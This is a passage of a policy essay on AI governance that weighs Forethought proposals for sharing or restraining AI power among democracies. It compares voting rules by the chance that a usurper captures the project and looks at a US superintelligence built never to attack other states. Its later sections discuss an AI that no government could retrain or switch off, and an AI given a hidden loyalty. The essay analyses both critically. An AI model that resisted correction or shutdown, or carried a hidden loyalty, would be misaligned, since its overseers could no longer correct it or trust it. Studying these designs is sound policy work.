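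The note argues that if a world government is a real possibility, it would be better for a coalition of democracies to run the project than for one country, because the other members could oppose a government that turned authoritarian. The note also argues for excluding autocracies, partly on the evidence of a survey in 24 countries. Overall, 64% of people surveyed thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join such a project.

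Each country's share of the votes would be fixed in advance. If each person had one vote, a country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Giving each country one vote would mean that around 100 small countries each had at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. However, fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. The arrangement would be temporary, like the first agreement for Intelsat, the satellite organization founded in 1964. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat and gave up its majority when a permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Countries outside the AI project would get a large share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to attack it.

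How much protection this offers depends on the voting rules. Suppose the same six democracies face the same independent risks, and the governments that fail vote together to capture the project.

| Voting rule | Failed governments needed to capture the project | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| US has more than half the votes | US alone | 20% |
| US has 40% and the others 12% each, simple majority | US and one other | 8% |
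| Same votes, two-thirds majority | US and three others | 0.2% |

A common shock would again put all three figures at 5% or more. The stricter rule also has a drawback, because the United States could block any decision with 40% of the votes. More importantly, votes protect the project only if it abides by them. If most of the data centres were on American soil, an American usurper could send in troops, and the risk would return to about 20% regardless of the treaty's terms.

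The atomic bomb is a discouraging precedent because it shows that even a democracy can abandon an agreement once it no longer needs its partners. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as an example of how countries could share decisions about AI. In it, the United States and Britain promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress, most of whose members had never heard of the agreement, stopped the sharing of atomic secrets, and in 1948 Britain gave up its veto.

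Outsiders would also be less able to restrain a joint project than a national one, as the Forethought note accepts. If the project included every country in the chip supply chain, nobody outside it could withhold components. The note presents all these recommendations as weakly held, and argues only that the prospect of a world government makes them more attractive, not that they are best overall.

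### Separate national powers

If each democracy held its own AI, a usurper in one would have no direct control over the others' models. This arrangement comes closest to the independence the calculation assumes. But most middle powers couldn't afford a frontier model, and rivalry between the holders might increase the risk of war. National projects would also not make any country's AI programme safer from its own leaders.

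Forethought suggested a less demanding version in 2025, in which democracies would distribute data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain among themselves and ensure that many parties, within and across countries, kept access to frontier AI. The chip supply chain is already spread across several democracies. If allied countries also hosted a large part of the computing power, someone who seized power in Washington would control less of it from the start. This seems a more useful precaution than a treaty about votes, and it would not require a middle power to catch up with the frontier.

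### Whether many bargainers make better rules

Davidson also thinks that sharing power among many states leads to better rules. A government that wants others to agree can't simply point to its own benefit, so it appeals to fairness or the common good, and the agreement tends to reflect those values. He told 80,000 Hours that countries do this at the United Nations even when each is fairly selfish. Bargaining also lets parties with different priorities each get most of what they want. For example, a party that cares mainly about the environment can trade with one that cares mainly about using resources in space.

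The Helsinki Accords of 1975 are a good example of selfish bargaining producing a rule that helped democracy. The Soviet Union wanted 35 states to recognize Europe's post-war borders, and in return it signed commitments on human rights that it had no intention of keeping. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then used those commitments against their own governments.

The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 shows how the same process can go wrong. Fourteen states agreed on rules for dividing up Africa and promised to protect its people and suppress the slave trade. No Africans took part. The conference helped King Leopold II of Belgium acquire the Congo, where his forced-labour regime killed an enormous number of people. The states made the kind of high-minded promises Davidson would expect, but these did not protect people who had no power to bargain.

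A rule that many governments can accept may still be undemocratic. If several AI powers were autocracies, the easiest principle for everyone to accept might be non-interference in each other's affairs, which would suit dictators. Davidson's argument is more convincing for bargaining among democracies, whose governments have to defend the result to their voters. It is also more convincing for questions such as how to divide resources in space, where all the parties want something and none is asking another to give up power at home.

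### Building superintelligence to leave other states alone

In his Forethought essay, Davidson writes that if middle powers see the United States heading for total dominance, they should first demand a pause. A pause would only buy time, so his fallback is an American superintelligence that would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. Those countries would still fall behind economically, but their citizens could be very rich in absolute terms. A variant would also require the AI to guarantee other countries equal access to frontier models.

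In the optimistic case, the United States would give up very little. It could still grow rich and protect itself, and in return other countries would cooperate and would have no reason to attack its data centres or threaten nuclear war.

If it worked, the design would greatly reduce the harm an American usurper could do abroad. A 20% chance that American democracy failed would no longer mean a 20% chance of failure for the world, because the new ruler would inherit an AI that refused to conquer anyone. The design would not protect Americans unless the AI also refused to help with a coup at home.

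Davidson himself doubts that the commitment could be made binding. It would bind only if the United States couldn't escape it by retraining the AI, switching it off, building a stronger one, passing new laws or bombing the data centres. Other governments would also have to verify this, which would take more than inspecting the training run. They would have to judge whether the AI could hold out against every person and every other AI that might try to disable it, which he compares to predicting who would win a civil war. In the version he thinks realistic, the United States gradually hands control to such an AI, with no clear moment after which people could no longer take it back.

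The proposal also conflicts with the Forethought coup report, which recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control in case they take part in a coup. An AI that no American government could switch off would be a reliable guarantee for Britain or Japan, but nobody could correct it if its makers had got its goals wrong or someone had given it a hidden loyalty.

A rule against attacking other countries would leave other ways to dominate them. Davidson, citing his colleague William MacAskill, told 80,000 Hours that the first country to capture most of the sun's energy in space could account for more than 99.99% of world production without infringing on anyone. The rule's drafters would need to decide whether to allow that, and whether propaganda or a threat to withdraw AI counted as interference. If the rule covered every state's sovereignty, it would also protect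 dictators from outside pressure, which could make it harder for democracy to spread.

Middle powers could ask for weaker commitments now. Davidson suggests they demand to see the written rules for the powerful AI that the US government uses and argue that military AI should obey international law. A future president could reverse both commitments, but they would be much easier to verify than a superintelligence that nobody can override.
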